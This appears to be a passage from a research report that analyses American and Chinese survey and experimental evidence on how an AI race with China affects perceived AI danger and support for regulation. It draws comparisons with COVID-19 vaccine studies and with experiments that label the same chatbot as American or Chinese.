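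The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the researchers' shorter account of the experiment, puts that decrease at 27 percent, though the share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent is probably a relative change in the average answer. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, and we leave out people who did not know, the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43. That is a drop of nearly a third, but only because the original average was close to zero. Elsewhere Zhang and Dafoe call the decrease slight, which seems the better description.

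The Musk and Hawking groups both read the same warning about poorly understood systems. If the warning had lowered support by making people think military AI was less reliable, it should have done so in both groups. Yet only 13 percent of the Hawking group disagreed with more investment, slightly fewer than in the control group. Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning, or the Musk group may have been put off by the thought of a world war rather than faulty machines. The Musk group's result may also have been due to chance. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons with the control group, and if none of the messages had any effect, at least one comparison would still look statistically significant about a quarter of the time.

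### What the null results mean

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment doesn't show whether news of an AI race with China affects American opinion, because every group read about the race and both statements mentioned it again. The experiment compared people who had read only the news with people who had also read an argument about the race.

Many respondents may also have believed the nationalist message before they read it. In a separate part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate Chinese AI research. Forty-six percent rated the US above average or best in the world, and 53 percent said the same of China. Someone who already thinks China is doing very well would learn little from a leaked memo about its progress.

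With about 500 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the nationalist message's effect on agreement with military investment runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5, or slightly wider after allowing for the survey's weighting. So the message almost certainly did not raise agreement by anything like the 14 points Gallup found when it mentioned other nations' autonomous weapons. The results may differ because the first mention of a rival affects opinion and further detail adds little.

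A null average effect could also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. The memo's comparison with the Manhattan Project, for example, might persuade one reader that America must win and remind another how badly the nuclear arms race could have ended. We would then expect more strong answers on both sides in the nationalist group, but 21 percent of that group strongly agreed with military investment, compared with 23 percent of the control group, and 5 percent of each group strongly disagreed. Respondents may instead have skimmed the short news item and answered as they would have anyway. The researchers suggest testing stronger material, such as op-eds or videos, that explains how military investment could make cooperation less likely. Many respondents apparently saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation, since the correlation between their answers to the two statements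 was only −0.05.

The same survey might contain a better test of perceived danger. Zhang and Dafoe asked, apparently after the arms-race messages, how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity. The term meant machines better than the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Overall, 34 percent expected it to be bad and 27 percent good. Anyone with the individual responses could check whether the nationalist group was more optimistic than the control group. Groups of 500 would probably be large enough to detect a difference of 8 points or more, though the control group's exposure to the race would still be a problem.

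### Danger, leadership and the price of caution

Later polls have asked Americans how dangerous AI is, how much it matters that the US leads, and what they would give up for safety. Headlines often conflate these questions.

The share of Americans who think AI is dangerous depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument in May and June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a Politico poll in September, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Later that month, 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).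 Some of the rise may reflect a real change in opinion, because several prominent people in the industry issued alarming warnings in September. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could consistently say that it is not likely, that it is a real possibility and that she is concerned about it.

Voters can believe AI is very dangerous without making it a priority. Jain reports that only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. It is therefore at least plausible that some people believe AI may kill everyone and still care more about beating China.

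For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the US to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat, and 22 percent said not too or not at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent said extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Twelve percent of Americans thought the US was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead.

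*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew's 43 percent rises to 77 percent if "somewhat important" is added to the stronger answers, so the two polls may reflect much the same opinions. Neither poll required people to give anything up for leadership, so the results don't show what they would choose if it conflicted with safety.

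When polls present AI safety as a tradeoff, the results depend on what respondents are asked to give up. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would hold AI companies to independent safety standards even at the cost of slower progress, and only 9 percent would not. That question mentions slower development but no rival country. In December 2025, Fox News had asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks to the US and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. The question mentions China only as a reason for rapid development, so respondents could choose caution without accepting that the US would fall behind. They might even have thought that careful development would win the race.

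Politico's poll presented respondents with a trade-off, asking whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk. Goddard reports that respondents were split and that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

But opinion doesn't always split when a question states the trade-off explicitly. Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter regulation that might cede America's lead to China, and a majority preferred the regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) adds that more Republicans favoured it than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies "less competitive globally", and majorities of both parties' supporters chose the rules. The same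 survey found majority support for maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress. So people want both, and most choose safety when they have to choose. The results may differ from Politico's because "stricter rules" sound less harmful to America's position than slowing down, since many people presumably doubt that rules would hand the lead to China.

In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a plurality agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the US. In terms of the acceptance threshold, this is close to asking whether C, the harm from going without the system, is greater than L, the loss if it fails. Someone who is very afraid of the Chinese government could agree whatever she thinks of AI. The project concludes that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions, but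 that rapid development remains a minority position.

### One sample, several wordings

Different companies' polls are hard to compare because their samples, dates and the policies they cover all differ. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls voters about AI, asked the same 1,007 likely voters many related questions on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them through opt-in web panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings.

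One question presented the argument that the government should help American AI companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", and then officials' worry that unreviewed models could create national security risks. Voters preferred a focus on safety review over AI opportunity by 69 percent to 19. The next question replaced foreign competitors with "red tape" that would slow American innovation, and voters preferred formal review by 68 percent to 20. Support for review was two points lower when the question mentioned foreign competitors than when it mentioned red tape among both Republicans (62 and 64 percent) and Democrats (74 and 76 percent), but these differences are too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

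The apparent lack of effect from mentioning a rival may reflect how the poll was written. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) show that foreign competitors appeared only in the introduction to the question. The pro-industry option was about "helping American companies develop AI quickly", while the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. The result might have been closer if the wording had said that review could let China develop the technology first. The questions also came one after the other, so some people may have repeated their previous answer for consistency.

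A later question in the survey asked which goal mattered more in AI policy. Keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage was the choice of 71 percent, while 17 percent preferred to give developers "the freedom to innovate and bring benefits of AI to the public". Support for the first goal was similar among Democrats (77 percent) and Republicans (74 percent). This question presented rivals as a reason to restrict AI, whereas the earlier one presented them as a reason to hurry. A voter can consistently give the cautious answer to both, so being worried about China doesn't necessarily mean wanting to go faster.

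The alternative offered can matter even more than the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents chose a temporary ban on building more powerful systems when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of what people want, and even weaker evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

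The question that mentioned China most explicitly was about developing shared safety standards with other countries. Voters read that opponents say such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent still supported shared standards and 26 percent opposed them. Among Republicans, 49 percent were in favour and 33 percent were opposed. Support was lower than for any of the eight wordings about federal oversight. The mention of China may have contributed, but so may the involvement of foreign governments. In a Fox News poll the previous month, voters chose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently, and 51 percent chose coordination. Fox News (2026) reports that six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. The party gap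 was 6 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll but about 20 points in the Fox News poll, where the alternative was to act alone and the choice itself did not mention China.

### Do people who prize the lead see less danger?

People who would rather race than slow down may think AI is as dangerous as everyone else does but fear a Chinese lead more. In that case, the race has changed their priorities but not their perception of risk. Alternatively, they may see less danger in AI. If they see less danger because they want to win, that would be the kind of motivated reasoning this report examines.

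The parties differ a lot in how much they value the lead, so comparing them is a rough test. A national poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026 seems to favour the priorities explanation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a report for the AP-NORC polling centre, finds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. They diverged on competition with other countries. Yet 76 percent of Democrats and only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That answer depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is and partly on how much they value speed, so two people who fear AI equally could answer differently if one of them also feared China. But wanting human control to be a priority is not a measure of perceived danger either, because people may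 want control over a system they think is perfectly safe.

The Politico poll asked about danger more directly, and there the parties differed. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. An outright pause in development had the support of 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters.

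The difference in perceived danger could explain at most about 8 points of that 14-point gap, if we assume that Trump and Harris voters who see the danger favour a pause at the same rate, and that those who don't see it share a single lower rate. Since 70 percent of Harris voters see the danger and 58 percent want a pause, at most 83 percent (58/70) of those who see the danger can want one. A 10-point difference in perceived danger would therefore change support for a pause by no more than about 8 points. At least 6 points or so would have to come from something else, such as the value Trump voters place on the lead or a dislike of government restrictions.

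This calculation is suggestive at best. If each group had about 700 people, either gap could easily be off by 5 points, and the yes-or-no measure doesn't capture how dangerous people think AI is. It counts a Harris voter who thinks extinction is probable the same as a Trump voter who thinks there is a moderate chance of it. But Landymore reports that the 17 percent of Americans who were "almost certain" AI could wipe us out were evenly divided between the two camps, so there was no sign of a party difference at that extreme.

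Party also correlates with many other attitudes, so it helps to look at other groups. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) break down its June answers by gender and age as well as party, and Pew published similar breakdowns of its leadership question the same month.

| Group | US lead extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute) | Prefer safety review to AI opportunity (AI Policy Institute) |
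|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Democrats | 34% | 61% | 74% |
| Men | 50% | 47% | 66% |
| Women | 36% | 65% | 71% |
| Youngest adults (under 30 for Pew, under 35 for the institute) | 26% | 41% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 73% | 78% |

Republicans and men value the lead more and worry less about AI, as we would expect if wanting to win made people see less danger. But if the two samples are comparable, this can't fully explain the gender difference. Men are 14 points more likely than women to value the lead and 18 points less likely to be concerned about AI, so the first difference could not account for all of the second even if everyone who valued the lead were unworried for that reason.

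The pattern by age is the opposite. Americans over 65 are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider the lead extremely or very important, yet they are also the most worried about AI and the most supportive of safety review. Wanting to win clearly doesn't stop older Americans from worrying, but it might still reduce their worry somewhat. Older people could differ from younger ones in many other ways that make them more anxious about new technology, and they might have been even more anxious if they didn't want to win.

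Group averages can't show whether valuing a lead over China affects how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Comparing the perceived danger of people who consider the lead extremely important with that of people who don't would help, but the published breakdowns divide people by characteristics such as party, age and education, not by their answers to other questions. Answers to questions that trade regulation off against the lead can't replace that comparison, because they may reflect both perceived danger and the value placed on the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including the US and China, finds that people who see AI as high-risk are more supportive of regulating it. Someone who rejects regulation in order to beat China may therefore see little danger, value the lead, or both.

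Even a correlation between valuing US leadership in AI and seeing little danger in the technology would be hard to interpret. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications thought US leadership more important, after accounting for sex, education and age. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and likes it may want the US to lead in AI and see little to fear from it, without China influencing either opinion. But concern about Chinese leadership hardly varied with familiarity in RAND's survey. To test whether fear of a rival makes AI seem safer, pollsters would probably do better to ask people how much they fear a Chinese lead than how much they value an American one.

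## COVID-19 vaccines developed in an international race

In 2020 several countries hurried to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. The American government called its programme Operation Warp Speed, and Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Most people knew that the work was unusually fast, and researchers asked them directly how safe they expected the vaccines to be. Surveys on AI and weapons rarely included such questions. Vaccine studies can therefore help show how a race affects people's beliefs about a product as well as their willingness to use it.

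The main experiments varied either how quickly a vaccine arrived or which country had made it. None told people that a rival was ahead and then asked about the safety of their own country's vaccine, so we have to infer the likely effect of a race from these results.

### Speed as a sign of danger

For *Influence of rapid COVID-19 vaccine development on vaccine hesitancy*, Rosenthal and Cummings (2021) surveyed 216 American adults in the first week of July 2020, five months before American regulators authorised any COVID-19 vaccine. They asked participants to imagine the first one approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would become available next week, in one year or in two years, depending on the group. Participants then rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with statements about risk ("The vaccine would cause serious illness"), efficacy and their own willingness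 to take it.

People thought the next-week vaccine was riskier than the one-year vaccine and expected it to work less well than the later ones. The date explained about 3 percent of the variation in perceived risk that the researchers' other measures left unexplained, and 4.5 percent for expected efficacy. For perceived risk, that implies a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between the groups furthest apart. On average, people in the next-week group neither agreed nor disagreed that the vaccine was risky, while the other groups disagreed.

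Willingness to be vaccinated did not differ significantly between the groups. With only about 72 people in each, the experiment would have missed an effect of 0.4 standard deviations about a third of the time, so speed may have reduced willingness too. But it may not have, because a vaccine that arrives next week spares people a year without protection. That should make them accept more risk, so someone could think the vaccine riskier and be just as willing to take it.

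The extra worry was not obviously a distortion. *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Daziano, 2022) reports that Moderna began its large final trials only in late July 2020. A vaccine approved in early July would therefore probably have skipped that stage. It is reasonable to trust such a vaccine less, just as the missile official should trust her own side's system less when she sees signs of haste. We cannot tell whether people lowered their estimates by the right amount, because nobody asked them how much testing they thought each vaccine had gone through.

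Other studies also suggest that people connect speed with danger. In *Influences on Attitudes Regarding Potential COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, 66 percent of respondents said they would be vaccinated if a vaccine became available within 30 days, and 74 percent if it took six months. Safety was the most common reason for refusing the earlier vaccine. The people Brown, Waite and colleagues interviewed for *It seems impossible that it’s been made so quickly* had expected a much slower process. They took the speed as a bad sign because they felt they lacked credible information about it.

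For some people, complaints about speed may be an excuse. *Faster Vaccine Development Could Save Lives*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center, an American think tank, reports that about two thirds of those who called fast development a very important concern also disliked vaccines in general. That can't explain the whole result of the July experiment, because random assignment should have spread such people evenly across the three dates. But belief in vaccine conspiracies accounted for about 22 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in perceived risk, roughly seven times as much as the date did.

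### Fast work or skipped checks

A vaccine can arrive early because people worked efficiently or because they left something out. *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment designed to separate these explanations, run with 2,030 adults in Germany in March and April 2021. Each participant read about a hypothetical vaccine authorised through either an emergency procedure, which requires less data, or a more thorough accelerated procedure. The emergency review took 5 or 20 days, and the more thorough review took 20 or 150 days.

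When both reviews took 20 days, the share of people who intended to be vaccinated was 13 percentage points higher with the thorough review than with the emergency one, and the share who trusted the vaccine was 12 points higher. Lengthening the emergency review from 5 to 20 days raised both shares by only 5 or 6 points, and lengthening the thorough review from 20 to 150 days had no significant effect. People apparently objected to speed mainly when they had reason to think the reviewers had not examined the vaccine properly.

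Trust in a vaccine is closer to a reliability judgment than an intention to be vaccinated is, though the two are not quite the same. Angerer and colleagues conclude that changes in trust explain most of the changes in intention. However, the European Union used the thorough procedure for its own COVID-19 vaccines, while the United States and Britain used emergency authorisation. Respondents who recognised this may have been expressing some confidence in European regulators as well as a preference for careful review.

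Political pressure is another reason to suspect that regulators will skip checks. *The Effect of Frames on COVID-19 Vaccine Resistance* (Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, 2021) reports an August 2020 experiment with 1,123 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Most read one of six mock news stories about a vaccine, and a control group read nothing. One story, headlined "President Trump Pushing for Rapid Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine", raised the worry that the FDA might give in to political pressure before the November election.

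Readers of that story rated their likelihood of being vaccinated 0.34 points lower than the control group did on a seven-point scale (p = 0.06). The researchers treat this as evidence that the story increased resistance, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranges from a decrease of about 0.7 points to a very small increase. Democrats did not react noticeably more than Republicans, which is slight evidence against simple dislike of Trump as the explanation, although the party groups were small.

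Another story presented the rush as a scheme to enrich drug companies and extend government control, but had no detectable effect. Both stories described a rush, but only the one about Trump gave readers a specific reason to think the regulator would do its job badly. That would fit the German result. However, a story headlined "A COVID-19 Vaccine is Neither Effective nor Safe" also had no significant effect, so differences between groups of about 150 people may not mean much. Palm and colleagues did not ask readers how safe they thought the vaccine was, so we can only guess that the Trump story worked by making it seem less safe.

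The pressure in that story came from an election, not a foreign rival. An international race might worry people in the same way if they think it leads regulators to cut corners. But many would probably consider beating China a more respectable reason to hurry than winning an election, so the effect could be weaker or even reversed.

### A rival's vaccine

Other experiments tested vaccines for a *country-of-origin effect*, a change in the rating of an identical product caused by the country named as its source. *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect among 1,971 American adults in July 2020. Each person saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and chose one vaccine or neither from each pair. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including efficacy, side effects, type of authorisation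 and country, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

People were 13 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese vaccine than an American one, and 4 points less likely to choose a British one. Emergency authorisation, the nearest thing to a sign of haste, reduced the chance of choosing a vaccine by only 3 points compared with full approval. This effect is much smaller than the German one, possibly because participants could already see figures for efficacy and side effects, so the type of authorisation gave them less new information.

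Participants also rated how likely they would be to take each vaccine on its own. A Chinese label lowered the share who were at least slightly likely to take a vaccine by 10 percentage points, while an increase in efficacy from 50 to 90 percent raised it by 9. On average, a Chinese vaccine with 90 percent efficacy was therefore about as attractive to respondents as an American one with 50 percent efficacy.

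Daziano's experiment varied both a vaccine's country of origin and the time since its successful trials, which was either three or six months. The 2,723 American participants, who answered in October and November 2020, disliked Chinese vaccines and preferred vaccines that had been around longer. If we ignore differences between kinds of respondent, the main coefficients of Daziano's preferred model imply that an American vaccine's advantage over an otherwise identical Chinese one was worth about 49 percentage points of effectiveness, and three extra months were worth about 11. The country mattered more than the three extra months, although people might have been much more bothered by a vaccine only three days past its trials than by one three months past them.

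Both experiments measured support, so they do not show that participants thought the Chinese vaccines less safe than the figures in front of them.

### Doubt, hostility and loyalty

Someone who turns down a vaccine with better figures because it is Chinese may not believe the figures. American officials had concerns about the non-standard trials behind Sputnik V, for example, and a person who remembered that could reasonably discount a Russian claim of 90 percent efficacy. Other people may dislike the Chinese or Russian government so much that they dislike its products too, or may be loyal to their own country and prefer whatever it makes.

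Doubt about the figures makes her judge the vaccine less reliable, possibly for good reason. Hostility and loyalty could change only her choice, or they could also lead her to expect more side effects than the evidence indicates.

Kobayashi, Howell and Heinrich (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy, State Bias, and Covid-19*, use the term "state bias" for both hostility and loyalty. They cite a YouGov survey whose results are hard to explain by quality alone. Chinese respondents rated an Iranian vaccine more highly than an American one. Respondents also preferred their own country's vaccine to those of countries with excellent reputations for medicine. Germans, for instance, favoured a German vaccine over the next most popular one by 28 percentage points.

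The study used a real vaccine, developed together by the German company BioNTech and the American company Pfizer, which the researchers could truthfully describe as coming from either country. This let them hold beliefs about quality steady. Days after the companies announced in November 2020 that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, 582 people in Germany and 661 in the United States read a news story that named only one of the companies and its country, then said how soon they would take the vaccine.

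The label made no clear difference in either country, even among people who felt cold towards the other country. But the estimates were imprecise, and many people may not have noticed the label. When asked to summarise the story, only 32 percent of Americans who read the German version mentioned the country, and only 6 percent of Germans who read the American version did. The result is weak evidence against an effect of loyalty, and even weaker evidence about hostility towards a rival, because Germany and the United States are allies.

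The British vaccines in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues provide another rough estimate of the effect of loyalty. If Americans trust British medicine about as much as their own and have nothing against Britain, the 4-point penalty for a British vaccine comes mostly from loyalty to their own country. The other 9 points of the penalty for a Chinese vaccine would then come from doubts about Chinese quality or hostility to China.

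National loyalty may matter more in China. In a Chinese survey, *Institutional trust, scientific literacy, and information sources*, people's views of which vaccines were safer and more effective helped predict a preference for American vaccines, but not for domestic ones. Trust in the government and in scientists did predict a preference for domestic vaccines, but trust in scientists could be a judgment about quality, so this result may not be purely a sign of loyalty.

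### The 2023 experiment

Heinrich, Kobayashi and Motta (2024), in *Which foreign vaccine should the government purchase in a pandemic?*, removed loyalty from the comparison by leaving out American vaccines. In September 2023 they asked 1,110 US residents to imagine a flu pandemic in which no American vaccine would be ready for at least six months. Each participant rated 12 hypothetical vaccines from China, Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom, for a total of 13,320 ratings. The paper's abstract gives the number of vaccines as 20, which doesn't match that total.

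A table described each vaccine's efficacy, side effects and other features, and stated whether the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed it. Participants rated how warm or cold they felt towards the vaccine and said whether they favoured the US government making it available. Chinese or Russian origin lowered support for making a vaccine available by 0.45 to 0.49 standard deviations compared with German or British origin. A drop in efficacy against severe illness from 70 to 50 percent lowered support by less, 0.34 to 0.37 standard deviations.

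The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case warmth towards the vaccine. They analysed endorsed and unendorsed vaccines separately, with similar results. In one half of the data, Chinese or Russian origin lowered warmth by 0.45 standard deviations. With origin held constant, each standard deviation of warmth went with 0.87 standard deviations more support. Origin had a remaining direct effect of −0.06, so its total effect on support was

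(−0.45 × 0.87) + (−0.06) ≈ −0.45

and warmth accounted for about 87 percent of it.

The analysis can't show that Americans reject these vaccines out of feeling rather than doubts about safety. Someone who expects a Russian vaccine to be dangerous will feel cold towards it, and so will someone who merely hates the Russian government. Heinrich and colleagues chose a question about warmth partly because it would capture many aspects of a vaccine's perceived quality at once. The two questions also appeared together below each vaccine, and the answers were so closely related that they may largely reflect the same attitude. The analysis also relies on the assumption that nothing else affected both answers, because warmth was not randomly assigned.

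The WHO endorsement is more informative. It raised warmth and support by about 0.2 standard deviations but did not narrow the gap between countries. If Americans had rated Chinese and Russian vaccines lower because they doubted the data, the endorsement should have helped those vaccines more than German and British ones. The persistent gap favours hostility as the explanation, unless participants distrusted the WHO's judgment of Chinese and Russian vaccines in particular.

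The effect of origin was a little smaller among vaccines with poor figures. This slightly supports doubt as an explanation, because people who discount impressive claims from China and Russia would have less to discount when the figures are poor. *Examination of Preferences for COVID-19 Vaccines in Hungary Based on Their Properties* describes an Israeli study that also suggests doubt matters for some people. Members of the public chose an American or British vaccine with 60 percent efficacy over a Chinese or Russian one above 90 percent, but physicians were willing to take the more effective vaccine if it had been evaluated by FDA standards. A researcher could separate the explanations more directly by asking participants how often they expected each vaccine to cause serious side effects, whatever the table stated.

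### Whose product, and how much haste

News of a race can affect opinions of both sides' products. An American may learn from it that her own country's vaccine is coming quickly, which will probably make the vaccine seem riskier if she suspects that someone is skipping checks. The news may also draw her attention to a Chinese vaccine, which many Americans like less than its figures, taken at face value, would justify. She could come to think less of both vaccines. If her opinion of the Chinese one fell more than her opinion of the American one, she would become more likely to choose the American vaccine despite trusting it less than before. A survey that recorded only her choice would make her look more confident in it. The same problem could arise when people compare AI systems labeled American and Chinese.

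The wording of the news also matters. "We must finish before China does" suggests haste at home, while "China already has one that works" suggests that the technology is feasible, without necessarily implying that anyone at home is cutting corners. The vaccine experiments on speed are a reasonable guide to how people might react to the first message, but have little bearing on the second. Much talk of an AI race contains both messages, so it could raise or lower people's estimates of reliability, depending on which they take more seriously.

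People also have an unusual reason to be careful about vaccines, because they take them into their own bodies. Employers, government agencies and armies choose many AI systems for other people, and a mistake may harm strangers. Someone who would worry about a rushed injection might not question whether a rushed missile system was ready. The 2023 experiment partly addresses this difference. Its participants judged which vaccines the government should make available to everyone, and the country of origin still strongly affected their judgments. In the experiments on speed, researchers mostly asked people about vaccines they might take themselves.

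A rival's success was also less threatening in the vaccine race than it can be in an arms race. The main danger to Americans in 2020 was the virus, and a Chinese vaccine did not make going without an American one any more dangerous. If China had been willing to share, its vaccine might even have made waiting for an American one easier. A rival's missile system can make going without one much more dangerous, which gives people a stronger motive to believe that their own side's system is ready. Vaccine studies could easily miss motivated reasoning that appears only when the rival itself is the threat.

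## The same AI system labelled American or Chinese

Many Americans turned down Chinese vaccines that had better figures than American ones. Researchers can test for a similar country-of-origin effect in AI by giving everyone the same system and varying only the country in its description. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 403 adults from a nationally representative American sample.

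Participants first said how much they agreed with one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". They then read about a new chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, debated the statement with it for three rounds, and said again how much they agreed with the statement. Both chatbots were really OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

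The chatbot was persuasive under either name. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the chatbot's side, average agreement rose from 25 to 36. The label did not clearly affect this change, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations. Participants insulted the chatbot or its origin in only 4 of 543 messages to DiscoveryAI and 6 of 666 to ZhengheAI.

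This is weak evidence about reliability, because a person can find an argument convincing without believing its source is usually right. The trust ratings are more useful.

### What the label did to trust

The trust questionnaire had eleven items on a seven-point scale. Six measured what the researchers call human-like trust, including whether the system is honest and cares about users' well-being. The other five measured functionality trust, or whether the system works well and is competent, reliable and dependable. Functionality trust is close to a reliability judgment, although participants were not asked to estimate how often the chatbot would make mistakes.

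Human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower for ZhengheAI than for DiscoveryAI. Functionality trust was almost identical for the two systems (p = 0.976). Given the sample size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the label's effect on functionality trust runs from about −0.2 to +0.2 standard deviations. If people's reliability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as in the drone experiment proposed earlier, that is about 5 points in either direction. So the label almost certainly didn't change reliability ratings by 10 points, but it could have changed them by 3.

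The label probably affects the two kinds of trust differently. The same people answered both sets of items, and if their answers correlate at 0.5 or more, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two effects less than about 1 percent of the time.

The participants who remained had certainly noticed the label, because the researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country afterwards. In the experiment on the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, by contrast, many readers apparently missed the vaccine's nationality. But excluding people from the chatbot study may have affected its two groups unequally. The message counts imply that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Perhaps more people forgot that DiscoveryAI was American. If so, the American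 group lost more of its inattentive members, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

The label might have had more effect on its own. Both descriptions also called the chatbot "state-of-the-art" and placed it at the forefront of its country's AI research, so anyone who would normally expect a Chinese chatbot to be worse had just read that this one was excellent. Participants also gave these ratings before using the chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers asked about its objectivity instead of its reliability, and the label had no clear effect on those answers either.

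Americans rated a vaccine lower if it was Chinese but did not do the same for a chatbot's competence, perhaps partly because they think well of Chinese AI. Far more of them told Pew that China was ahead than that the US was, and respect for Chinese engineering could have offset some dislike of China. The low stakes may also have mattered, since people lose little by admitting that a rival's chatbot works.

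As a rough test of national loyalty, Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, an inflated belief in one's nation's greatness combined with resentment that others fail to recognise it. If people rated the American chatbot as more competent because they wanted it to be, those high in collective narcissism should have shown the largest gap. They did not, and the researchers could again rule out anything but a small effect. People high in collective narcissism did, however, trust both chatbots more than others did.

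### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. All of them had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product, and each rated both DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT.

*Cognitive trust*, which included items on whether the system works accurately and reliably, averaged 3.58 out of 5 for DeepSeek and 3.50 for ChatGPT, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. *Affective trust*, which included willingness to share one's feelings and ideas with the system, averaged 3.44 for DeepSeek and 3.18 for ChatGPT, a gap about three times as large. In both countries, then, the system's origin mattered more for affective trust than for cognitive trust.

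However, this survey is correlational and compares two real products. People in mainland China often have to reach ChatGPT through a VPN or an unofficial copy. One of the cognitive items asked whether the system runs accurately and reliably "with few technical issues", and a user whose connection keeps dropping could truthfully rate ChatGPT lower. The questionnaire also asked about DeepSeek first and introduced it as a specialist in Chinese and multilingual text. The gap was only 0.08 points on a five-point scale, so these factors could explain it.

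The gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT was larger among people with more trust in government. Among people whose trust in Chinese institutions was one standard deviation below average, cognitive trust was nearly equal, at 3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT. Among those one standard deviation above average, it was 3.81 for DeepSeek and 3.62 for ChatGPT. People who trust regulators may reasonably trust regulated products. They may also want a Chinese system to succeed, and the survey can't separate these explanations. People with more institutional trust also rated ChatGPT higher, so some of them may have been more trusting in general or more inclined to agree with survey items.

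*The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026), which Huang and colleagues cite, reports four studies, apparently experiments, in which consumers were more willing to adopt content from a domestic AI system when the content was about their own country. They had no preference when it was about a foreign country. This counts against simple loyalty as the explanation, since loyalty should have favoured the domestic system on every subject. The researchers attribute the preference to a belief that domestic systems handle domestic matters better. The preference weakened when effort had gone into adapting a foreign system to the local market. Adopting content is a form of support, but here it seems to rest on a belief about competence.

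### What a label can justify

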